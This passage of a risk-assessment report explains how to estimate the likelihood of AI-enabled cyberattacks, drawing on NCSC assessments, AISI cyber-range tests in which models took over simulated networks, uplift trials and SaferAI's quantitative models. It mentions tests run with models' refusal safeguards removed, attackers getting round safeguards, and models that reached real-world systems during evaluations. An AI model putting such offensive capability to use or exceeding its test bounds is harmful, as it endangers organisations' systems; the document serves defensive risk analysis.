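The 2025 assessment identified the right area about eleven months before Anthropic announced Mythos. It predicted that the benefit would go to skilled attackers who could adapt AI models or build their own, but the jump came from a general-purpose commercial model. Its prediction that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation has only mixed support from the VulnCheck data in the previous section.

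The table's "unlikely" for 2025 and "likely" for 2026 refer to different events, so they don't show a single estimate rising. The first is about attacks that need no human help, and the second is about any AI-enabled attack on infrastructure, which is a much easier condition to meet. In 2025 the NCSC had already called it highly likely that AI would contribute to a greater threat to infrastructure. Because the agency changed its questions as well as its answers, nobody outside it can work out how far it raised any one probability. If it answered a few of the same questions in each assessment, risk owners could see how much its estimates had changed.

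News reports can also remove the uncertainty. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) uses "will" in its headline but "is likely to" in its text. The agency's own press release, the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, describes the UK in its headline as "facing" such attacks within two years. A risk owner who copies such a headline records a near certainty where the agency meant 55–75%. Even that range should not go into a register without adjustment, because it covers AI-enabled attacks of any severity, not the reasonable worst case.

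### Asking before the result is known

The biosecurity survey suggests that experts are more useful when asked in advance how a new capability would change their risk estimates. Its participants expected the AI result years later than it came, but they had already estimated how it would affect the risk. A risk owner who accepted the median expert's view could therefore raise the likelihood from 0.3% to 1.5% on the day the result arrived, without organising another survey.

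A register's owner can do the same by asking experts a conditional question in advance: if a test shows X, what is the probability of Y? For the 100 firms, X might be an independent tester's report that a freely downloadable AI model broke into a fully updated copy of their systems in at least three of ten attempts. Y would be the event already in the register, a destructive intrusion at a given firm within two years. The experts should also estimate the probability of Y if the test does not show X. If their answers are 11% and 2%, the test is worth listing in the register as a review trigger, meaning an event fixed in advance that requires a new estimate. If the answers are 4% and 3%, the result would hardly change the estimate, and the owner should look for a more informative test.

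The condition has to be something that will be observed. Elite Exploit Uplift refers to a study at the end of 2025 that measures what a quarter of professional hackers can do. Such a study would be expensive and hard to recruit for, and Halstead and Righetti had to use other evidence to judge whether models had reached the threshold. A test that someone already runs regularly is a better choice, even if it measures the danger less directly.

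Respondents may also interpret the condition in different ways. Some respondents to the worm survey took uplift for individual hackers as a sign that criminal groups and states would have gained abilities too. That interpretation is right for a risk register, because its owner wants to know how likely an attack is once the news arrives, whatever caused the increase. An AI company deciding whether to release a model instead needs to know how much risk the release itself would add. Survey questions should specify which of these estimates respondents are being asked for.

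*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may happen. The predictions can be checked only after an attack. But an answer to a conditional question can change a register's likelihood score before anyone has been harmed, although the answer's accuracy may remain unknown for years.

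Asking early may also reduce the underreaction seen in the laboratory experiments, because it makes bad news harder to explain away. If the register already shows that a successful break-in would raise the likelihood from 2% to 11%, the owner can still argue that the test was flawed, but has to do so in writing and against a figure agreed before anyone knew the result.

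## Red-team tests and what they reveal about likelihood

The condition in a conditional estimate has to come from a test. Testers have three main ways to find out what attackers could do with AI. They can have an AI model attack a simulated network, compare people who have AI help with people who don't, or attack an organisation's own systems with its permission.

These designs inform different parts of the risk calculation. A simulated network measures the success probability of one AI model, working alone, against one target. A trial with two groups of people measures uplift, meaning how much the tool raises a person's speed or chance of success. An authorised attack on live systems comes closest to measuring the success probability against the organisation in the register, with its real staff and defences. No design measures the attempt rate, because the testers decide how often to attack.

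### AISI's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published results from a series of simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines with planted weaknesses. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. In 2026, AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, although its earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, put the figure at 14 hours.

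That paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, each with a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run, with a larger budget, reached step 22. That is 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the expert work (6 of 14 hours), because the later steps are harder. Counting steps can therefore overstate how close a model is to completing the attack.

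In red-team tests, AI models first completed a full simulated attack in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs but failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. By May it had completed both, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

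| Published in 2026 | Network | Model | Complete runs | Active defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | none (16 steps on average) | none |
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) | none |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | none |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | automated only |
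| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | automated only |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | automated only |

Ten runs are too few to measure a moderate improvement. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones nine times across two batches of ten runs in April and May. If its chance of success had stayed the same, the second batch would still have contained six or more of those nine successes about 18% of the time.

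The runs are cheap. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download. The cost per success may be higher, though, because GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 only as far as step 11 and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

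### Zero Energy

AISI built its hardest network, Zero Energy, to imitate a company that does sensitive commercial research, and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and the NCSC reviewed its design. Each model received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research part of the network.

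AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

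Headlines quoted the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and some compared it with the five months AISI had spent building the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. The comparison doesn't measure how long human attackers would need. Because the network has no planned route, there is no fixed list of steps to count, so Zero Energy's results can't be placed on the same scale as those from The Last Ones. AISI considers the new network much harder but can't say by how much.

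A configuration error made the task easier than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but they could reach internal systems that an outsider would first have had to break into. AISI treats this as the position of an attacker who already has a foothold, and it plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. For a risk register, the December result is best read as the chance that an intruder takes control after getting in, since it provides little evidence about the chance of getting in.

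### People with and without AI help

Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Measuring that requires an uplift trial, in which the organiser gives the tool to randomly chosen participants and compares their results with the other participants'.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) followed this design, although it concerned biology rather than computer networks. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

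With only 25 people in each group, that result does not rule out a useful amount of help. If individual scores had a standard deviation of two points, the standard error of the difference would be 2 × √(1/25 + 1/25), or 0.57. The 95% confidence interval for the biologists' gain would then run from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 2.0. The trial also used a model much weaker than those of 2026, and it scored written answers, which can improve without making an attack more successful.

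A risk owner would prefer a trial that counts successful break-ins, but it would have to be large. Suppose hackers succeed 10% of the time without AI and 20% of the time with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the organiser would need about 200 people in each group. A trial with 25 people per group would usually miss the doubling, even though it would matter a great deal for the likelihood estimates in a risk register.

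Hacking competitions offer larger samples but weaker comparisons. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results from Hack The Box, a platform for security exercises. Teams with AI solved challenges faster, while the top human team solved more of them. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those with it may have differed in skill or experience. In a likelihood estimate, greater speed would increase the number of attempts the same attackers can make in a year, whereas solving harder challenges would increase their probability of success.

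### Attacks on an organisation's own systems

The Bank of England's CBEST scheme tests the live systems of important financial firms. Specialists first study which attackers threaten the firm and how they operate. Authorised testers then imitate those attackers, and only a few of the firm's staff know about the exercise. A CBEST test therefore includes things a simulation leaves out, such as real employees, old equipment and a security team that might miss the attack.

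Red-team tests take a lot of preparation, and the testers have to stop before they cause damage. The results also become outdated. A bank that resisted testers in 2024 was facing people who imitated that year's attackers, so an estimate of attackers' chance of success based on that test may now be out of date, even if the bank has changed nothing.

AI makes some kinds of self-testing cheap enough to repeat often. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study from 2026, describes a month in which nine government organisations used AI models to search their own published code for flaws. They recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, about £32 per finding. They fixed all the critical flaws and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

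Not all 407 findings would let an attacker cause the harm in a register. Other protections already covered some of them, and the teams were reading code rather than breaking into services. The £32 excludes the cost of the staff who checked the results. Still, the code had passed extensive checks before publication, so earlier reviewers had missed real weaknesses.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which models attacked a copy of AISI's own research platform, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Automated reading of the source code produced the most reports marked "high" or "critical", but an experienced engineer judged many of them less serious or impossible to exploit.

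Red-team tests like these lead to repairs, which should make the probability of a successful attack lower than the test implied. The reduction may be small if the models would find another route. Repeating the test after the repairs would show whether they do, and the register should use the second result.

### Ten successes in ten runs

An AI model that breaks into the same test network in all ten of its runs could still have a success probability well below 100%. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of ten successes is p¹⁰. That chance is 35% when p is 90%, 11% when p is 80%, and 5% when p is 74%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true probability is at least 74%.

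For GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes, the same method gives a success rate of at least 78%. For Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 runs, the 95% range is about 7% to 65%.

These figures apply to one model on one network, with one budget and one set of instructions. More runs narrow the range, but they can't correct a flaw that all the runs share. For example, all 23 successful attacks on Zero Energy began with the same unintended access, and a hundred more would have had it too.

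The ten runs were all on one network, so they count as a single observation about the other networks that a register covers. Suppose that the model either can or can't break into any given network, and that the tester picked the test network at random. Breaking into that one network shows, with 95% confidence, only that the model can break into at least 5% of networks. An assessor who began by treating every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely should now expect 67%, with a 90% range from 22% to 97%. If the tester had instead run the model once on each of ten randomly chosen networks, ten successes would have raised the minimum from 5% to 74%.

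AISI designed Zero Energy to be hard, so its compromise gives some reason to think that many ordinary networks would also be compromised. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC reasons similarly, and thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks. Networks that don't meet basic security standards are most in danger. The agency also says that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It now considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

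### The stages outside the test

A break-in on a test network is only part of the event in the register. The 100 firms in the earlier examples each faced one serious attempt a year, with a 1% chance of success before the jump. Suppose that 1% came from three stages: attackers had a 10% chance of getting in, then a 20% chance of taking control, then a 50% chance of finishing before defenders stopped them.

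A test like Zero Energy helps estimate the chance that an attack succeeds at the middle stage. If the firms' networks resembled the test network, ten successes in ten runs would put that chance between 74% and 100%. The table shows the effect on one firm's two-year likelihood with the attempt rate unchanged.

| Getting in | Taking control | Finishing unstopped | Two-year likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
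| 10% | 20% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 74% | 50% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% | 18.1% |

The uncertainty from having only ten runs hardly matters here because 7.1% and 9.5% are both in the 5–25% band. The untested stages matter far more. If AI-run attacks are so conspicuous that defenders stop 90% of them, the likelihood falls back to 2.0%, its level before the jump. If AI also doubles the chance of getting in and defenders do no better than before, the likelihood reaches 18.1%. A risk owner with money for one more test should spend it on entry or detection rather than on further runs against the same network.

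### Why tests can overstate the risk

The largest omission from these tests is alert defenders. The Last Ones had none and did not penalize the models for actions that would have set off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team to investigate or respond. AISI therefore can't say whether the models would have escaped notice on a live network.

In AISI's exercise on its own platform, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the AI agent's activity, while a more advanced one recognised some of the aggressive behaviour as abnormal. How much the tests overstate likelihood therefore depends on what monitoring an organisation has and whether anybody is watching it. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thinks attacks like those on Zero Energy would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders respond in time. A median GPT-6.2 Astra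 run started at 5 pm would end before 8:30 the next morning.

The targets are also simpler than real ones. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 observes that this gives the attacker fewer possible ways in but also less to search. Other differences clearly favoured the attacker. AISI had to switch off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates issued from September 2026 onwards.

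AISI also tested the OpenAI models without the safeguards that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. The results therefore overstate what someone could do with the public version. The overstatement is smaller for attackers who can get round the safeguards, and it will disappear if an equally capable model becomes freely downloadable.

### Why tests can understate the risk

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that increasing models' token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved their performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this improvement. AISI stopped Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, although the model was still making progress near that limit.

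An attacker can try again after a failure. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent runs has an 83% chance of at least one success in five, as long as the failed runs don't alert the defenders. If the register counts a whole campaign against a firm as one attempt, the success rate of a single run is too low an estimate of the campaign's likelihood of success.

Tests can also underestimate a model's ability if its instructions are poor. AISI says it probably underestimated the downloadable models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It also says GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompting. The teams in *When AI Leaves the Lab* got their best results by dividing the work into narrow tasks and having experts direct it, and they concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how people used it. AISI's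 models attacked the simulated networks without such help.

A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. When Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower test in April, AISI cautioned that the model had got stuck on the office systems before reaching the industrial ones. An assessor who had recorded "AI cannot attack industrial control systems" would have been wrong by May.

The main reason to expect a test to understate risk over a two-year period is that later models can succeed where the tested model failed. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successors always did. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports the same difference on real software, where GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

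AISI has tried to measure the pace of AI cyber progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 AISI revised the figure to 4.7 months, and two new models then substantially exceeded both trends. Over two years, task length would grow 8-fold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second. It would be wrong to multiply a register entry by either number, because task length does not measure likelihood. But the two numbers differ so much that a test in the first month of a two-year period may reveal little about the last month.

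The relevant attackers may get these abilities well within that period. AISI found in July that downloadable models performed about as well on its cyber tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, an equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra would be freely available between March and June 2027, leaving attackers at least 18 months to use it before an estimate made in December 2026 expired. AISI warns that its July figure is not a prediction of whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps.

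Real networks can also be easier targets than hardened test networks. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means. These were accidents, so they don't provide a success rate, but they show that some live systems lacked the protections AISI built into Zero Energy.

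### Evidence about attempts

A successful run that costs $168 removes one obstacle to frequent attacks, since $20,000 would pay for about 119 runs at that price. But the price does not indicate how many people want to attack or which targets they would choose.

Evidence about attack attempts has to come from observing attackers, and in 2026 it lagged behind the tests. Five months after the first complete run on The Last Ones, Martin still reported no rise in attacks to match the surge in software repairs. By late November, however, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Total attacks may have risen by less, because some attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

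The attacks the NCSC described did not resemble those on Zero Energy. Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to other models. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI instead added speed, scale and persistence, at a lower cost.

For a register, this looks more like a rise in the attempt rate than in the success probability. If attempts on each of the 100 firms tripled while the success probability stayed at 1%, the two-year likelihood would rise from 2.0% to 5.8%, and the score would go from 3 to 4. An owner who relied only on tests of the most capable models would have looked for the change in the success probability instead of the attempt rate.

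## Models that combine test results, records and judgement

A risk owner has to combine several kinds of evidence to allow for changes in both the attempt rate and the success probability. Records show roughly how often attackers tried before a capability jump, and red-team tests show how well an AI model performs at certain stages of an attack. Experts have to estimate the rest, including how many attackers will adopt the model and how much damage they will do.

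In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published one of the first systematic attempts to combine test results, records and judgement in modelling AI-assisted cyber attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

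### The formula and the six steps

Each SaferAI model estimates the harm that one kind of attack does worldwide in a year:

expected harm = N × A × P × D

N is the number of attackers, counting a gang as one. A is the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year, so N × A is the total number of attempts per year across all targets. P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage from a successful attack, in dollars. The formula separates N from A because AI could bring in new attackers or let existing ones attack more often.

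The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that people can estimate, including the steps of the attack.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers who get no real help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities on which the other estimates will depend. SaferAI uses AI models' scores on benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks.
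5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if attackers had an AI model with a given score.
6. Fit a probability distribution to each answer and combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation, which means calculating the result many times with randomly drawn values.

### A ransomware gang and a medium-sized firm

In one of the nine scenarios, a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million uses ransomware supplied by a larger criminal group. The gang gets into a firm of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software exposed to the internet, steals the firm's data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom.

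Nobody publishes a count of such gangs, so Murray and colleagues estimated one from other statistics. They started with about 700 groups that use other criminals' ransomware and assumed that about 200 were gangs of this size. They estimated that 40% of those gangs attacked firms of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to 10, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

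The 40% figure for theft with encryption is a weak part of the estimate. Several of the sources consulted put the share of ransomware cases involving data theft between 83% and 96%, although some of those cases involved no encryption. Using 90% instead would give about 21 gangs and double the estimated harm.

For the success probability, the baseline gives each step's chance of success if the step before it has succeeded.

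| Step | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 30% |
| Gaining administrator powers | 70% | 21% |
| Moving through the network | 65% | 13.7% |
| Encrypting the systems | 80% | 10.9% |
| Getting paid | 30% | 3.3% |

Making each chance conditional on success at the previous step changes the result. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at any step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 30% of the time. The chance that a gang completes two steps is then 45%. Squaring the average chance per step, 60%, gives only 36%, because it ignores the fact that most gangs that complete the first step are skilled. An expert who considers only gangs that have already got in should therefore put the chance of success at the next step at 75%, not 60%.

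AI can raise the chance of success at any one step in the table to 100% at most, but there is no such limit on the number of gangs or attempts. If AI made getting in certain and changed nothing else, the chance of encrypting a firm's systems would rise from 10.9% to 18.2%.

### From benchmark scores to estimates

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks as key risk indicators. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench consists of real software flaws that an AI model has to find, exploit or repair. Each factor in the scenario depends on one of these benchmarks.

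Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine took part. For each of ten factors, the experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated the factor's value if each task were the hardest one the attackers' AI could solve. This made 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons and answered again.

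The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of gangs. Some expected AI to bring in new gangs. Others replied that technical skill is not the main barrier, because a newcomer has to be accepted by an established criminal group, and one such group demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about the number of attempts. Some pointed out that AI could do the most time-consuming technical work, while others doubted that gangs would want the extra attention from police.

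The model also needs an estimate of where current AI stands on each benchmark, which takes some rough conversion. In October 2025 the best published BountyBench result came from an OpenAI system that had found five flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so Murray and colleagues treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and no others. This credits it with 12 flaws it had missed and ignores its three hardest successes.

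### Multiplying uncertain numbers

Monte Carlo simulation is easiest to understand with a case small enough to work out by hand. Each of the 100 firms in the earlier examples had a rate of 0.01 destructive intrusions a year. Suppose the experts think a new tool will multiply the number of attempts by 1, 3 or 9, and the probability that an attempt succeeds by 1, 2 or 4, with each value equally likely. The nine combinations give rates from 0.01 a year, which is no change, to 0.36 a year, which is 36 times as high.

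Using only the middle values, 3 and 2, gives the two-year likelihood of 11.3% from the earlier examples. The average across all nine combinations is higher, at 16.7%, because the high combinations raise it more than the low ones reduce it. Two of the nine combinations put the firm in the top band, above 25%, so a risk owner who used only the middle values would miss a 22% chance of being in that band, as well as the higher average.

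With ten factors that can each take any value in a range, nobody can list the combinations, so a computer draws a random value for each factor and repeats the calculation thousands of times. For quantities, SaferAI draws from a distribution with lower limit a, most likely value m and upper limit b, whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6.

SaferAI treats 1 and 40 as the 5th and 95th percentiles for the number of gangs, so its actual limits are wider. If the limits were 1 and 40, with 10 most likely, the mean would be 13.5.

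### Claude as the expert

Eight of the nine models contain no human estimates of AI's effect. Gathering such estimates is slow and suitable experts are scarce, so Murray and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the quantities are multiplied together, the estimated harm would be about 37 times lower if N, A and D were each 70% lower. In the full simulation, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times Claude's.

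That does not show which is right. Claude may have been too cautious, in which case the other eight models understate the risk. But human experts can also exaggerate, as respondents to the worm survey did when they put the baseline damage at ten or more times the historical average.

### What the nine models indicate

The table describes each scenario and its main result for the AI of October 2025, all from Claude's estimates.

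| Attacker | Attack | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing and invoice fraud | largest rise in risk of the nine |
| Very small group | Data theft with bought passwords | more attacks, but no higher success rate |
| Very small group | Stealing passwords to sell | risk rose, though not every factor did |
| Crime gang | Flooding a website with traffic | risk rose, though not every factor did |
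| Crime gang | Ransomware, medium-sized firm | more gangs and more successful attacks |
| Crime gang | Ransomware, large firm | risk fell |
| State-level group | Sabotage of a regional power network | risk rose |
| State-level group | Sabotage of a major power network | risk rose, with little AI help on advanced exploits |
| Elite state unit | Espionage against an arms maker | all four factors fell |

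Risk rose in seven scenarios and fell in two. No single factor drove every increase, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Among the steps of an attack, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. It didn't consistently help either weak or strong attackers more.

The two falls are probably at least partly artificial. Claude's rationale, that unreliable AI tools might slow down expert attackers, is plausible. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. For example, if the baseline for a factor is 10, with limits of 1 and 40, and the estimate with AI is 11, with limits of 6 and 16, the most likely value rises but the mean falls from 13.5 to 11.

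Risk was significantly higher even than this in a version where AI could solve the hardest tasks on both benchmarks. The human experts' estimates rose steadily with task difficulty, and more steeply for BountyBench than for Cybench. Claude's estimates sometimes fell as the tasks got harder, which makes no sense because an AI model that can solve harder tasks can also solve the easier ones.

Uncertainty also generally grew with AI capability. In the human experts' ransomware results, a few very high outcomes pulled the average above at least three-quarters of the simulated values. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and suggest using the results to compare risks and see whether they are rising or falling.

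A risk owner also can't copy the totals into a register, because they cover the whole world. If 10 gangs each made 20 attempts a year and succeeded 10.9% of the time, there would be about 22 successful attacks a year. If those were spread evenly over 100,000 suitable firms, each firm would have a 0.04% chance of suffering one over two years. The proportional increase is easier to transfer, provided the firm resembles the targets in the scenario.

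### How a Bayesian network works

SaferAI runs its simulations on a Bayesian network, which is a diagram with probabilities attached. Each node represents something uncertain, such as whether a filter stops an email, and has a list of possible states. Arrows show which nodes affect which, so an arrow from "filter" to "click" means the chance of a click depends on what the filter does. A node with no incoming arrows has one probability for each state. Any other node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

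When new evidence changes what is known about one node, Bayes' theorem updates the rest. Updates run along the arrows, from causes to effects, and against them, from an effect to its likely causes.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks for judging when AI makes a cyber risk intolerable. It compares them with fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes but are hard to update as conditions change. The worked example is AI-assisted phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into giving away information or opening something harmful.

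The illustrative network models whether an employee opens a malicious email. Some nodes represent the attack, such as the AI's command of language and the credibility of the message, and others represent defences, such as email filtering. The evidence for the nodes comes from AI benchmarks, red-team tests, reports on attackers' methods, historical counts and studies of employee behaviour.

### One new finding in the phishing network

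A simplified version shows how the updating works. It has four nodes: whether the attacker uses a capable AI model, whether the message is highly credible, whether it passes the filter, and whether the recipient clicks. The click rates come from a 2024 experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, in which 54% of people clicked links in AI-written personalised messages and 12% clicked links in ordinary ones. The other numbers are invented.

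| Type of message | Passes the filter | Recipient clicks if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Highly credible | 40% | 54% |
| Ordinary | 10% | 12% |

Suppose 30% of phishing messages come from attackers with capable AI. With AI, 90% of messages are highly credible, and without it 10% are. Overall, 34% of messages are highly credible, and the chance that a given message leads to a click is

0.34 × 0.40 × 0.54 + 0.66 × 0.10 × 0.12 = 8.1%.

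A new intelligence report then finds that 70% of messages come from attackers with capable AI. Changing only that node raises the share of highly credible messages to 66% and the chance of a click to 14.7%. If the organisation then installs a filter that stops 97% of highly credible messages, the chance of a click falls to 1.5%. Such a filter is plausible, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages in the same experiment, with no false alarms. However, a laboratory result may not hold against attackers who adapt.

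The network can also be used to infer causes from their effects. Under the original assumptions, learning that an employee clicked raises the probability that the attacker used AI from 30% to 72%. SaferAI's networks can't be used this way between the steps of an attack, because the experts were asked only for the probabilities needed to calculate overall success.

Historical counts are harder to convert into probabilities. Jackson and colleagues report that phishing attacks rose by 311% between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025. But ChatGPT appeared only about halfway through that period, and the count doesn't show how much of the rise AI caused. The researchers acknowledge that evaluation results still can't be turned into probabilities in a standard way. They also warn that industry reports, a major source of baseline figures, may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products.

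### When an AI model solves every task

A key risk indicator stops distinguishing between AI models once they reach the top of its scale. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of tasks in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in 2025. Models that can take over a whole simulated network are probably too capable for puzzles like these to measure. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both solved every task, SaferAI's risk model would assign them the same risk, although only GPT-6 Astra could complete AISI's hardest network.

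In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues therefore require benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. That solves the problem only when the risk model is new. Replacing a benchmark means asking the experts again, which can take up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario. This delay comes when AI is advancing fastest.

Before a harder indicator is needed, a risk owner can ask experts about one, such as the share of ten varied test networks that an AI model can take over. The register can list a near-perfect score on the old benchmark as a trigger for review. Until that review, the owner should treat the old risk model's estimate as a minimum.

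### When factors rise together

Attackers tend to make more attempts when each attempt is more likely to succeed. SaferAI's method keeps some of this correlation by drawing all the factors in each simulation from the same expert, so that one expert's high estimates are used together. According to the methodology paper, however, the model does not measure how the number of attackers varies with the success probability.

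In the nine-combination example, suppose the two multipliers always rise together, so the only possible pairs are 1 and 1, 3 and 2, and 9 and 4. The average two-year likelihood is then 21.5%, compared with 16.7% if the multipliers are independent. Treating them as independent would also understate the chance of both extremes. The chance of being in the top band is 33% rather than 22%, and the chance that nothing changes is 33% rather than 11%.

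Defences can fail together. If two security measures each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if both depend on the same login server, an attacker who controls that server may disable them together. Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a cable fire that disabled many safety systems at once. A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause as a node with arrows to everything it affects, but only if the person building the network thinks to include it.

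### When the links are older than the jump

SaferAI's links are based on experts' views of what a benchmark score means. Those views date from 2025 and reflect the defences, criminal markets and AI tools of that time, so they can become out of date even if the benchmark scores are current.

Claude's estimates gave attempts per attacker a minor role, because more attacks would attract more police attention and need more equipment. That judgement may already be out of date. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in November 2026 looked mainly like a rise in attempts. The extra attacks could have come from new attackers, so this does not refute the models, but it is a good reason to ask about attempts again.

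Phishing is an earlier example. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which AI matched human experts' 30% click rate only under optimistic assumptions about AI progress. Two years later, AI matched human experts in an experiment, with both at a click rate of 54%.

SaferAI's models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not respond with new measures. If a tool is still behind safeguards, the risk owner therefore has to weight the result by the probability that attackers will obtain the tool in time, as in the earlier formula.

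### False precision and the nuclear precedent

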